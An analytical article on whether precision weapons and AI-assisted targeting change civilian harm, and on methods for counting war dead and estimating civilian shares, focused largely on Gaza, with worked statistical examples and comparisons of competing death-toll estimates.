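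Accurate weapons can also allow attacks on places that were once off limits. Schmitt (2005), in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, explains this through proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. For example, planners might expect 40 civilian deaths from hitting a rocket workshop in an apartment block with a large unguided bomb. The commander judges that excessive and cancels the strike. If a small guided bomb lowers the expected deaths to six, the commander judges that acceptable, and six people die in an attack that would otherwise not have happened. Schmitt concludes that allowing attacks on such targets, especially in cities, "results in a net increase in potential harm to the civilian population".

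*Proporsjonalitetsprinsippet og den militærteknologiske revolusjon* (Beck, 2011), a thesis at Norway's defence college, similarly concludes that better surveillance and weapons can greatly reduce collateral damage but also increase the number of targets that forces can attack, including targets mixed in with civilians.

All the additional attacks may be lawful. Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria killed thousands of civilians, yet sees no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful. The law permits extensive civilian casualties so long as the attacker doesn't target civilians, takes feasible precautions and doesn't expect excessive harm. Andresen traces the problem to the treaties' assumption that fighters and civilians would usually be in separate places, and proposes requiring attackers to consider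 whether the whole affected area is civilian or military in character. In the depots example, such a rule would mainly restrict strikes on homes, which a rule about weapon accuracy would not reduce.

A third possibility is that precision makes the people who approve strikes more permissive. The philosopher Henry Shue found signs of this in American military manuals, which Just World News' *H. Shue on advanced militaries targeting civilian infrastructure* quotes. The army's older manual limited military objectives to things that contribute effectively to "military action". By 1995 the navy's handbook had added anything that contributes to the enemy's "war-sustaining capability", which could cover much of an economy. A 2007 air force manual noted that earlier attempts to create unrest among an enemy population had involved attacking civilians directly, but said that precision weapons now allowed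 the United States to pursue such effects lawfully by attacking infrastructure.

The 2007 passage is strong evidence because it gives precision as the reason for a wider choice of methods. The navy's 1995 rule change is weaker evidence, because guided weapons were then still a minority of those the United States used. Schmitt puts them at only about a third of munitions even in Kosovo in 1999, so they can hardly be the whole explanation for the change. Evangelista (2023), in *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones*, separates the two developments. Greater accuracy makes it easier to spare civilians, but broad definitions of a military target continue to put them at risk.

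Approval can also become stricter. Schmitt observes that people judge an attacker more harshly when it has the means to avoid harm. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners modelled the weapon, fuze, angle and time of day for a strike, and any strike with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties needed the Secretary of Defense's approval, though no law required this. Beck thinks that recorded, reviewable decisions make officers more willing to follow the rules. Better estimates of harm can therefore support either a strict or a loose limit, and commanders and politicians choose which to set.

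Recent critics apply the same argument to AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that software can treat an unusual vehicle movement or a link in a phone network as grounds for suspicion. They say this results in "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets", and they cite around 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran as a reason to doubt claims of precision. That toll is serious, but a reader can't tell from the total whether the targets chosen put more civilians at risk or there were simply more strikes.

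Ben Daniel writes of Gaza that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". He argues that even if AI improves a single strike, it creates the political and institutional conditions for vastly more strikes, including on the homes of suspected junior militants. He also objects that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so thousands of separate approvals reveal little about the overall result. As a precedent, he says that the number of unintended victims grew as Israeli bombs became more accurate. That could be because greater precision led Israel to attack a wider range of targets, but it could also be because Israel fought more or larger wars for other reasons.

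### Would heavier attacks have happened anyway?

The critics assume that, without the precise tool, the attacker would have left many of the additional targets alone. Defenders can make a serious counterargument, the substitution reply, that the attacker would have attacked those targets anyway, with larger bombs or worse intelligence, and that the tool therefore saved lives.

Schmitt himself gives several reasons to believe it. An accurate weapon can carry a smaller charge and is less likely to need a second attempt. Planners who aim for a particular effect, rather than trying to wear down the enemy's forces, can attack fewer targets. The war may also end sooner. Air Power Australia (2013) goes further, arguing that modern air warfare has reduced casualties on both sides while ground combat, sieges and sanctions remain deadly to civilians. If a precise air strike replaces an artillery barrage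 or a siege, comparing it only with earlier air strikes will make it look worse than it is.

In the depots example, whether the tool saved lives depends on how many of the 500 additional home strikes the air force would have made anyway. Without the tool, each home strike would have killed four civilians. If the air force would have made all 500 additional strikes, 2,580 civilians would have died without the tool, compared with 1,890 with it, so the tool saved 690 lives. If the air force would have made none of them, only 580 civilians would have died, so the tool added 1,310 deaths. The tool increased the death toll if fewer than about 328 of the additional strikes (66 per cent) would have happened anyway. If the alternative was heavier strikes that would have killed eight civilians per home, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

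After Halevi told the Israeli cabinet that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. For Ben Daniel, this shows that the government wanted destruction on a scale that was only possible with AI, and that it needed a steady flow of nominated targets to get legal approval. A defender of the software could answer that a government that wanted this would have bombed heavily even without it. They disagree about whether the army's lawyers and commanders would have refused to attack without enough approved targets, and one reported conversation can't settle that.

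Target files from before the tool arrived would be much better evidence. If planners had rejected the same homes because too many civilians would die, or had never thought the occupants worth bombing, the later strikes are evidence of wider targeting. If the homes had been approved and were waiting for an aircraft, or the air force had routinely hit similar homes with heavier bombs, the later strikes are evidence of substitution. Militaries rarely publish rejected target nominations, but an investigator with access should ask for them.

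Substitution also implies that some other kind of attack became less common. In the example, the air force made as many depot strikes as before, so the new home strikes didn't replace them. The home strikes may have replaced shelling or house-to-house fighting, which air force records would not include. An evaluator would need the army's records for the same districts to see whether either began to decline when home strikes increased.

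It also matters when approval rules changed. If home strikes increased just after commanders raised the civilian allowance, and increased equally in units without the tool, the new allowance is a more likely cause than the tool. The Saudi and Emirati air forces provide a rough comparison. Bales and Mutschler report that when these forces flew against Islamic State in Syria under American intelligence, targeting rules and operational control, they kept more narrowly to military targets than they did in Yemen. The enemies and war aims also differed, but the comparison suggests that the rules mattered at least as much as the weapons.

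Misztal's claim that faster targeting shortens wars is harder to test, but investigators can at least look at what the additional strikes hit. If those strikes destroyed headquarters or missile stocks that the enemy could not replace, they could plausibly have shortened the war. There is much less reason to think the strikes saved lives later if most of them killed junior fighters whom the enemy soon replaced.

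## Counting the people killed

The examples in the previous section assumed that someone knew how many civilians had died. In a real war this is often the hardest number to get. Giger, in *Casualty recording in armed conflict*, describes two ways to get it. Recorders document only the deaths they have evidence for. They can often say who died and where, but their totals are usually too low. Estimators calculate the total number of deaths from a sample of deaths or from several incomplete lists. They can account for people whom nobody recorded, but they can't name them, and Giger notes that people rarely quote the estimate's margin of error.

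Most counts of war dead cover only people killed by weapons. Deaths from hunger, untreated illness or dirty water need a separate estimate, and a toll that includes them is not comparable with one that doesn't.

### Recording one incident at a time

Incident-based recorders start from a report that a particular strike harmed someone. Airwars' *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this. They search local-language news and social media every day, archive what they find, and look for names, photographs and video of the victims. Other staff try to locate the strike. They call a location "exact" only if they have images that prove it, so a report that names a well-known school does not qualify by itself. The researchers also check whether any military reported strikes nearby on that date. They then give the incident a provisional grade:

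- **Confirmed:** a military has accepted responsibility for the harm.
- **Fair:** two or more credible sources report the harm, and a military probably or certainly acted nearby that day.
- **Weak:** only one source reports it, though often with names or pictures.
- **Contested:** sources blame different forces.
- **Discounted:** the evidence shows that the dead were fighters, that another force was probably responsible, or that the incident probably harmed no civilians.

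Airwars grades the strength of the evidence, not the scale of the harm. A strike that killed a family of nine in a remote village may stay "weak" for years because only one neighbour posted about it. Anyone quoting an Airwars total should check which grades it includes. Including contested incidents, for example, can add deaths caused by another force to an air force's toll.

Sources often disagree about how many people a strike killed, so Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum. Suppose reports give four to six deaths for one strike, two for another, and zero to nine for a third. The total is then 6 to 17. The true number is probably well inside that range, because neither the lowest nor the highest report is likely to be right every time. But the range measures disagreement among the reports and is not a statistical margin of error, so if a fourth strike killed 20 people and nobody reported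 it, the range would leave them out.

Incident records are the most useful kind for judging how a force chooses its targets, because they connect deaths to a time, a place and often a weapon. They are also available during the war. Their main weakness is that they depend on someone surviving, having a working phone and being willing to speak. Håvard Hegre, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told the institute that the best sources count only deaths they are certain about, which leads to "systematic under-reporting". Researchers can also overcount, for instance by mistaking two reports of one strike for two strikes because the reports spell the village's name differently.

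Casualty recorders used to follow very different rules. In 2016 the Casualty Recorders Network, an international group of recording organisations, published the Standards for Casualty Recording after several years of consultation. According to Dardagan and Sloboda, who directed the body that hosted the network, a full record contains the name of each person killed, the date, place and circumstances, the weapon and, where known, the perpetrator. The 58 standards fall under five headings: organisational transparency, methodology, definitions and categorisation, security, and publication and sharing. Journalists can use these headings as a checklist. A recorder that does not publish whom it counts, where its reports come from and how it corrects mistakes deserves less trust.

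Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* describes how the Standards have been taken up since then. NATO and UN peacekeeping handbooks refer to them. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on casualty recording in 2022, and the UN human rights office followed with a global study in 2023. Every Casualty Counts promotes the Standards, and its account is mostly a list of official endorsements. It concedes that governments still treat recording as optional and that deaths have grown faster than the funding to record them. Annual deaths in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database, rose from 105,000 in 2020 to over 311,000 in 2022.

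### Lists of named dead

A list of names counts people, regardless of which incident they died in. The best-known current example is the register kept by Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration. According to the NZ Herald, it consists mainly of the dead in hospital morgues. From January 2024, relatives could also report a death through an online form. The ministry announced a running total every day and published the names less often. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts eight lists between October 2023 and March 2025 and says their completeness and quality varied widely.

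Names make a count easier to check. The ministry's lists give an identity number, age and sex for each person, so outsiders can look for duplicates or ask a family whether an entry is right. The lists are most likely to err by leaving people out. A body under a collapsed building never reaches a morgue, and if the whole family died, there may be nobody to report the deaths. A dishonest ministry could also add people who had died naturally or were still alive, and Israel repeatedly accused the ministry of inflating its figures.

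Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that was campaigning for a ceasefire, checked the ministry's list against a survey of its own staff's households. Its *Retrospective Mortality Survey in Gaza* (2025) covered 2,523 people in 436 households, with interviews between January and March 2025. The list included 88 per cent of the violent deaths for which the survey had an identity number, and none of the non-violent ones.

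This is good evidence against large-scale padding, but the sample was small. The death rate that MSF reports implies only about 50 deaths in these households, roughly 13 of them non-violent. Even if the ministry had listed one in ten non-violent deaths, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of these 13 were on its list. The 88 per cent figure is also probably higher than it would be for Gaza as a whole, because people who work in hospitals know how to register a death.

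Other comparisons found lower coverage. Airwars checked the ministry's list for people whom public sources had named as killed in the first three weeks of the war, and found 75 per cent of them. A later study did the same with people named in social media obituaries from the first nine months and found 54 per cent. The ministry's coverage seems to have worsened as the war damaged the hospitals it depended on.

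Even a complete list of the dead would leave out much of what someone needs to evaluate targeting. The ministry's lists do not show which strike killed each person, or whether that person died at home or in the street.

### Household surveys

A survey team picks households at random, asks what has happened to each member since the war began, and scales the answers up to the whole population. The team can find deaths that no hospital or journalist recorded.

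Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the first independent survey of this kind in Gaza, led by Michael Spagat of Royal Holloway, University of London. Over seven days from 30 December 2024, interviewers from a Palestinian polling organisation visited 2,000 households and asked each to list members of the immediate household who had been killed. The researchers weighted each person in the sample by the number of people in Gaza that person represented, then added up the weights of the dead, which gave a total of 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025.

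Suppose the households averaged five people. The sample would then include 10,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, and each person in it would represent 220. About 340 reported killings would produce an estimate of about 75,000, and a single invented or forgotten death would change the estimate by 220.

A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. Arab News' *What new research reveals about Gaza’s real death toll* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. If researchers repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true number. One bomb can kill half a household, so including or missing a few such households can change the estimate considerably. The interval would be narrower if people died independently of each other.

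The interval does not account for errors that come from how the survey was done. The survey misses households in which everyone died, which lowers the estimate. Two brothers who live apart may both report the same dead parent, which raises it, although asking only about the immediate household reduces this double counting. Interviewers also could not enter Gaza City, Rafah or the far north, and relied on people displaced from those areas. If the families who stayed there had more deaths, the survey undercounted deaths in those areas.

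The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, many of which would have occurred even in peacetime. The German broadcaster DW puts the excess at about 8,540.

### Estimating from overlapping lists

Statisticians estimate the total number of war dead by comparing lists of victims. If most of the names on one list also appear on another, probably few deaths are missing from both. Biologists have long estimated the number of fish in a pond in the same way, by tagging one catch, putting it back and checking how many fish in the next catch have tags. The method is called capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when there are more than two lists.

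Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a human rights group's list has 500, and 300 people are on both. Of the 500 people the group found, the hospital had recorded 300, or 60 per cent. If that share holds for all the dead, the hospital's 600 names are 60 per cent of the total:

*total deaths = names on list A × names on list B / names on both = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000*

Together the two lists name 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people, so an estimated total of 1,000 dead means that 200 are on neither list. Chance alone could move that total between about 950 and 1,050.

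Extending the figure from 60 per cent of the group's names to 60 per cent of all deaths assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a person on one list is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is rarely quite true in war. A well-known doctor who dies in a city centre will probably appear on both lists, while a displaced labourer who dies in a field may appear on neither. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of total deaths is too low.

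These numbers illustrate an example of this from Jewell, Spagat and Jewell's *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*. Of 1,000 people killed, 500 are certain to appear on both lists, and each list independently has a 50 per cent chance of including each of the other 500. Each list then has about 750 names, of which about 625 are on both. The formula estimates 750 × 750 / 625 = 900 deaths. Since the lists together name 875 people, an investigator would conclude that 25 were missing, when the real number was 125.

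The estimate can also be too high. If relatives go to the human rights group only when a hospital has not recorded the death, the two lists will share too few names. Researchers will also find too few matches if they fail to recognise one person under two spellings. In the first example, missing 30 of the 300 shared names would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,111. False names on either list also inflate it. No statistical technique can recover deaths that no list could have picked up.

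Researchers cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. With three or more, they can model some of the connections between lists, which is why Giger thinks the method generally needs at least three. Jewell and colleagues warn that some untestable assumption always remains, and that it becomes hard to explain even to trained statisticians. They recommend first publishing the estimate from each pair of lists, with a discussion of how that pair might be connected. If the assumptions look too weak, they prefer a well-documented minimum to a doubtful estimate.

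A team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine applied the method to Gaza in a study that *The Lancet* published in January 2025. According to the school's summary, *Gaza*, the team compared hospital morgue records, social media obituaries and the online survey of relatives. The team estimated 64,260 violent deaths between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The ministry had reported 37,877.

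eRaider's *Searching for high quality unbiased honest statistical research*, a hostile commentary, objects that none of the three lists resembles a random sample and that families might have reported relatives who had fled or died of other causes. It lists 7,581 names from the relatives' survey and 3,190 from obituaries, with 548 on both. The simple formula then gives 7,581 × 3,190 / 548, or about 44,100 deaths.

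That is still well above the ministry's figure, but it is almost a third below the study's estimate, so the result depends a good deal on which lists are included and how the model connects them. The figure may be low because a family that fills in an online form is probably also more likely to post an obituary, which would make the overlap between those two lists too large. The overlap between the morgue records and the form may be too small, because a family has less reason to report a death that a hospital has already registered. Nobody can tell from the lists alone how far these biases cancel out. The objection about false reports is harder to answer with this method, and the best reply comes from the household survey, which did not use the ministry's records.

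### How the Gaza figures fit together

Researchers took until 2011 to document 13,535 people killed or missing in the Kosovo war of 1998–99. Giger reports that a household survey and an overlapping-lists estimate were consistent with that number. For Gaza, however, people are comparing figures that cover different periods and count different things.

| Figure | Period covered | Deaths | 95% interval | Ministry's count |
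|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping lists (LSHTM) | 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024 | 64,260 violent | 55,298 to 78,525 | 37,877 |
| Household survey (Spagat) | 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | 75,200 violent | 63,600 to 86,800 | About 45,650 or 49,000 |
| Israeli officials, as quoted in the press | To January 2026 | About 70,000, without the missing | None | 71,667 |

The survey appears beside two ministry counts because news reports of the study give different figures, 45,650 in DW and 49,000 in Reuters. The lower number fits the running total that the UN was publishing at the time. The higher one presumably includes earlier deaths that the ministry added later, since an official toll for a fixed date can keep growing for months.

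Both studies estimate that the ministry's count is far too low, by fairly similar margins. The first implies that the ministry missed 41 per cent of violent deaths. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives about 35 per cent for the second. If the ministry missed 41 per cent of deaths, it counted 59 per cent, so the true toll is 1 / 0.59 = 1.69 times its figure, or 69 per cent higher. DW confused the share of deaths missed with the percentage increase when it described 75,200 as "about 40%" higher than 45,650. It is 65 per cent higher.

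Advocates have since applied the estimates to periods that the studies did not cover. UN Women's *Invisible No More* (2026) multiplies the ministry's count at the end of 2025 by 1.69 and concludes that more than 38,000 women and girls had died. The multiplier comes from the first nine months of the war, which had lasted almost 27 months by then. Using the survey's 35 per cent undercount instead would give about 34,500. Neither study measured how many deaths the ministry missed in 2025. If the ministry was adding earlier deaths it had missed, both results are too high.

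UN Women supports its method by citing "three independent analytical approaches" that reached similar answers, but only two of them are independent. In the third, Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues divide reported deaths by an assumed reporting rate, and they based their assumptions about that rate partly on the overlapping-lists study. Their model is still useful because it carries the uncertainty about the rate through to the final result.

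Israeli officials have moved closer to the ministry's number. ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*, a CNN report, says military officials told Israeli journalists in January 2026 that about 70,000 Gazans had been killed, not including the missing. The ministry's count that week was 71,667, about 2 per cent higher. A military spokesperson then said that the details "do not reflect official IDF data" and would not say whether the army had any such data. The officials may have made their own count or accepted the ministry's, so their figure is weak independent confirmation. But it makes the charge that the ministry inflated its count much harder to sustain, because the party with the strongest motive to dispute the total had largely stopped doing so in private.

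PBS's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026) reports that the ministry's count had passed 73,000 by June 2026. That number is most safely used as a minimum for violent deaths. It includes fighters, whom the ministry does not separate from civilians.

### What militaries count

Casualty tracking is a military's internal record of the civilian harm its operations cause. In principle it is the best source, because only the attacker knows every strike it made, the weapon it used and the target it intended to hit. A force that tracks harm can calculate its civilian harm rate each month and react when it rises.

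Bagshaw (2022), in *Committing to civilian casualty tracking in the future political declaration*, describes a small cell that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up in 2008 to record the date, place, type of operation and number of civilians harmed in each incident. By late 2009 it had enough data to look for trends. In January 2011 American staff noticed that rates of civilian harm were rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters, which changed how those operations ran. The rates came back down, though this does not prove that the changes caused the fall. Bagshaw takes the example from Larry Lewis, who wrote several Pentagon studies on civilian harm. A campaign-wide death toll would not have shown commanders which operations needed attention.

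Tracking fails when the military relies on aerial video, which misses people under rubble and cannot reliably be used to distinguish dead fighters from dead civilians. Damage assessors do not always interview witnesses. In 2019 Britain said that its operations against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had killed 4,315 enemy fighters and one civilian. Bagshaw cites Airwars' suggestion that Britain accepted only "observable" evidence, such as images of civilians near the target, and dismissed reliable reports from the ground. Under that standard, assessors do not count a family indoors before a strike, because the family is not visible on camera, and may not count them afterwards either.

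The clearest test of a military's own figures was an investigation by the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in November 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, where the same coalition had bombed Islamic State. They interviewed survivors and witnesses, looked for remains of weapons and compared satellite images. In three areas they tried to examine every strike they could identify, for a sample of 103. In that sample, one coalition strike in five had killed at least one civilian. The coalition itself counted civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, so the rate the reporters found was 31 times as high.

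With a sample of 103 strikes, the one-in-five rate could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 28 per cent. The bigger uncertainty is whether the three areas were typical, since all three were inhabited, whereas the coalition's 14,000 strikes included attacks on positions in open country. The reporters and the coalition may also have counted strikes differently, because the coalition could log dozens of bombs on one compound as a single strike. But these problems can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If only a tenth of all coalition strikes hit places like the ones the reporters visited, and the rest killed no civilians, the overall rate would still be one in 50, about three times what the coalition acknowledged.

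The coalition tracked civilian casualties and received data from outside groups, but Bagshaw reports that in Mosul and Raqqa operations moved too fast for the analysis to keep up, partly because too few people were doing it. Most of the cases the coalition investigated came from outside organisations rather than from its own concerns. If nobody had reported a strike, the coalition was unlikely to look into it, and the strike remained recorded as having harmed no civilians.

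### Why short, intense campaigns are recorded worst

All of these methods need time or access, and a short bombing campaign allows little of either. Surveyors can't knock on doors during heavy bombing. Separate lists of names take months to grow long enough to compare. Incident recorders can start at once, but they soon fall behind. If a team can check 10 incidents a day and 30 occur, it will have a backlog of 240 after 12 days. Clearing that backlog will take another 24 days, even if the strikes stop. By then, witnesses may have left and relatives may have taken down their posts.

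Death counts can be patchy, as they were for Israel's 12-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025. Qadirli's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* examines the records of ACLED, an organisation that logs violent events around the world and estimates how many people live in the area each attack affects. ACLED estimated that about 456,000 people lived in the areas affected by two strikes in northern Tehran's District 1, and it recorded around 62 deaths for one strike and 80 for the other. For strikes in District 5, it estimated that about 752,000 people lived in the affected areas and recorded no deaths.

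The zero might be accurate. Exposure measures only how many people live nearby, and a strike on an empty building in a crowded district can expose hundreds of thousands of people and kill nobody. The zero might equally mean that no report of a death reached anyone recording deaths. Qadirli mentions limited access, fragmented reporting and political sensitivity as obstacles. New violence later drew attention away, first when the Iranian state killed protesters in January 2026 and then when the American and Israeli war on Iran began in February.

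Recorders can miss a larger share of deaths when the number of strikes rises. This is a serious problem for anyone judging AI-assisted targeting, because the strongest claim for the software is that it lets a force strike faster. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes in a month and kills 200 civilians, and recorders document 180 of the deaths (90 per cent). The next month, using a new AI system, it makes 500 strikes and kills 1,000 civilians, and the overwhelmed recorders document only 500 (half). Recorded deaths per strike fall from 1.8 to 1.0, although the real figure was two in both months. An official could then cite an independent monitor's data to claim that each strike had become 44 per cent less deadly.

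An evaluator can partly guard against this by comparing the two months only after recorders have had the same amount of time to work on each, and by checking whether either total is still rising. If recorders never reached some of the sites, more time will not help, and someone will have to investigate on the ground, as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq. Their three areas may not have been typical, and visiting a random sample of strikes from each month would avoid this problem.

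## Establishing who was killed

Calculating the civilian share, the proportion of people killed who were civilians, requires judging each person's status or estimating it for whole groups. Often there is no evidence of whether a person was a civilian, so the result depends on what the person counting assumes.

### Classifying people without evidence

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of the first weeks of the war in Gaza, counts a dead person as a civilian unless local sources link that person to fighting or to an armed group. The evidence might be a group's flag on the coffin, a photograph in uniform or an announcement by the group. The researchers don't treat the attacker's claims as proof, partly because the US military has had to correct its claims about people it had named as militants.

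Soldiers in the field may assume that the people killed were militants. An intelligence source who accompanied Israeli troops says in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

Suppose strikes kill 100 people, of whom 60 are women, children or elderly men and 40 are younger men. There is good evidence that ten of the younger men were fighters and that five were civilians. Nobody knows whether the other 25 were fighters or civilians.

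| Treatment of the 25 unknown men | Civilians | Fighters | Unknown | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as fighters | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| Count them as civilians | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Report them separately | 65 | 10 | 25 | 65% to 90% |

The deaths and the evidence are the same in every row. A spokesman could truthfully say that 35 per cent of the dead were "known or possible fighters", and a headline writer might shorten that to "fighters". Treating people as civilians when their status is in doubt is the right rule for a soldier deciding whether to shoot, because the law presumes civilian status in such cases. Using the same rule to count the dead gives the highest civilian share that the evidence allows.

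Reporting the unknowns separately is the most informative option, but only if readers don't drop them from the calculation. Dividing 65 civilians by the 75 people of known status gives 87 per cent. Applying that figure to everyone killed assumes that the unknown men were as likely to be civilians as the people of known status, who were mostly women and children.

Better evidence would not resolve every disagreement, because some are about who qualifies as a civilian. Airwars would generally count a Hamas administrator as a civilian, whereas Israel considers Hamas mayors and ministers legitimate targets.

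### The Israeli military's database

In 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call obtained figures from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The database named 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, the army believed that 7,330 were certainly dead and another 1,570 probably dead, or 8,900 in total. The Gaza Health Ministry's toll was then about 53,000. If all 8,900 were included in that toll, 44,100 of the dead were not on the list of fighters, and the civilian share was 83 per cent.

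This calculation doesn't rely on Hamas to identify its fighters, because the names come from the army that killed them. But it counts everyone not on the list as a civilian. According to the journalists' sources, the list left out fighters whom the army had killed but couldn't name, and people who had fought without joining either group. It also left out Hamas politicians, whose status is disputed.

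Nobody has published a figure for the unlisted fighters, so the best a reader can do is test how much they would matter.

| Assumption | Fighters killed | Total killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the certain deaths | 7,330 | 53,000 | 86% |
| Certain and probable deaths | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 unlisted fighters | 13,900 | 53,000 | 74% |
| The same, if the ministry also missed 35% of all deaths | 13,900 | 81,500 | 83% |

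Every 1,000 additional fighters lower the share by just under two percentage points. The last row uses the undercount that the household survey found for January 2025, which cancels out the other correction and returns the share to 83 per cent. The database suggests a civilian share of roughly three-quarters or more, unless the army killed many more than 5,000 fighters whom it never listed. The wording in +972's headline, "at least 83 per cent", is too strong.

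Prime Minister Netanyahu said in 2024 that about one civilian had died for every fighter. If that ratio held for the 53,000 dead, 26,500 of them would be fighters, including 17,600 who were not on the list, almost twice as many as were on it.

The army confirmed that the database existed. In its first reply to the journalists, in late July 2025, it described its counting as "a complex intelligence process" and did not dispute their figures. Three weeks later it said the figures were "incorrect and do not reflect the data available in the IDF's systems", but did not specify which ones.

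Its public counts had moved up and down throughout the war:

- **November 2023:** more than 10,000 fighters killed, as a senior security official implied
- **December 2023:** 7,860, in an assessment for the government
- **February 2024:** 13,000, then 12,000 a week later
- **August 2024:** 17,000
- **October 2024:** 14,000 "with high probability"
- **January 2025:** 20,000, according to the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi

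A running total of the dead can't fall unless somebody has corrected an earlier number or changed the standard of proof. Both seem to have happened. A security source said that the early counts relied on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" they had killed, whereas the database required intelligence about each person. In one case that +972 describes, a battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. (A member of an armed group can be a lawful target while unarmed, so this testimony casts doubt on the label without proving that 98 civilians died.)

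Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials gave a figure similar to the database's. They told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024 that they had lost about 6,500 members, including politicians. Armed groups have reasons to understate their losses, so this figure only modestly supports the database's.

Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program told the journalists that, since 1989, civilians had made up a larger share of the dead only in the Srebrenica and Rwanda genocides and the siege of Mariupol. Such rankings are fair only if the counts for other wars treat people of unknown status similarly. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses ACLED data and puts the civilian share of deaths at 94 per cent for the offensive that began in March 2025. The increase from 83 per cent could reflect a change in the fighting or, again,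 a difference in how fighters were identified.

### Inferring the number of fighters from age and sex

Without a list of fighters, the civilian share of deaths can still be estimated from the ages and sexes of the dead. Few women, children or elderly people fight in most wars, so their share of the deaths is a rough minimum for the civilian share. In Gaza, they made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths in the first 15 months of the war, according to a household survey led by Michael Spagat and reported by Reuters (Ayyub, 2026). This minimum is slightly too high if some of the teenagers counted as children were fighters.

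Critics of Israel often quote this minimum as if it were the civilian share, as do some of its defenders. Doing so counts every dead man of working age as a fighter, including doctors, bakers and teachers. To correct this, an analyst has to estimate how many civilian men died, usually by assuming that they died at the same rate as women.

An invented town has 10,000 women and 10,000 men aged 18 to 64. A bombing campaign kills 300 of these women, 900 of the men, and 600 children and older people. Counting only the women, children and older people as civilians gives a minimum civilian share of 900 out of 1,800, or 50 per cent. Women died at a rate of 3 per cent. If civilian men died at the same rate, about 300 of the dead men were civilians. The exact number would be slightly lower, because some of the 10,000 men were fighters. The other 600 dead men were presumably fighters, which makes the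 civilian share 1,200 out of 1,800, or 67 per cent.

The estimated civilian share of the dead changes considerably if civilian men and women did not die at equal rates. Civilian men may face more danger because they go out to find food or dig neighbours out of rubble. If they died at twice the women's rate, 600 of the dead men were civilians and the civilian share rises to 83 per cent. If many civilian men had fled or were in detention, their rate might be half the women's, and the share would fall to 58 per cent.

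The method can fail badly when an air force attacks fighters in their homes. Imagine 100 strikes, each of which kills a fighter, his wife and their three children. Civilians make up 80 per cent of the dead. But because 100 men and 100 women have died, an analyst who assumes that civilian men and women die at equal rates would conclude that all the men were civilians. The assumption fails because fighters' wives live with the targets, while most civilian men live elsewhere. Real households often include a fighter's father or brothers, which makes the error smaller.

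Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad (2024) formalised the equal-rates method in *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*. They assumed that only males aged 15 to 64 could be fighters and fitted the model to the ages and sexes of the dead in several wars in Gaza. They estimated that fighters made up 62 per cent of the dead in 2008–09, 51 per cent in 2014 and 13 per cent from 7 to 26 October 2023. They acknowledge that civilian men might die at a higher rate than women, which would make the true share of fighters lower. Strikes on fighters' homes, which by most accounts were common in October 2023, would make it higher. Their interval for that month, 10 to 15 per cent, does not account for either source of error.

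Their study also reports an "index of killing civilians", which was 0.61, 0.96 and 7.01 for the three wars. They interpret a value above 1 as showing that civilians were "the primary focus of the conflict". In practice, the index is almost exactly the number of civilians killed per fighter killed. It can't show whom the attacker was aiming at because it doesn't compare a civilian's risk of dying with a fighter's. They estimate that about 860 fighters and 5,900 civilians died in those weeks. If Gaza had about 48,000 fighters, as the Israeli list suggests, and about 2.2 million people, a fighter was between six and seven times as likely to die as a civilian.

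The household survey allows a rough check on the Israeli database. Palestine Chronicle's *Over 75,000 Killed in 15 Months* reproduces the survey's breakdown of deaths: 22,800 children, 16,600 women and 32,900 men aged 18 to 64, and 2,870 older people. Gaza has roughly equal numbers of men and women of working age, so if civilian men died at the same rate as women, 16,600 of the men killed were civilians and 16,300 were fighters. Civilians would then make up 78 per cent of all the dead.

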